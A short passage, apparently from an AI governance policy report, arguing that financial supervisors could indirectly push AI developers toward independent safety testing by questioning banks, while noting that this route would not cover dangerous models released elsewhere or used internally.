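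Supervisors could use these recommendations to put indirect pressure on AI developers, though none of the recommendations is addressed to a developer. A supervisor can ask a bank what evidence it has that a model is safe to connect to its payment system. If supervisors in several countries asked for the same independent test, developers that wanted to sell to banks would have a commercial reason to put their models through it. Financial authorities in the EU and Britain also have legal powers to oversee technology suppliers that many banks depend on.

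This route needs no new international body, and supervisors already have the authority they need over the banks. But it would mainly improve the products that banks buy. A developer could pass a bank's reliability test and still release another model that helps people make biological weapons, or use a dangerous model internally without selling it to any bank.
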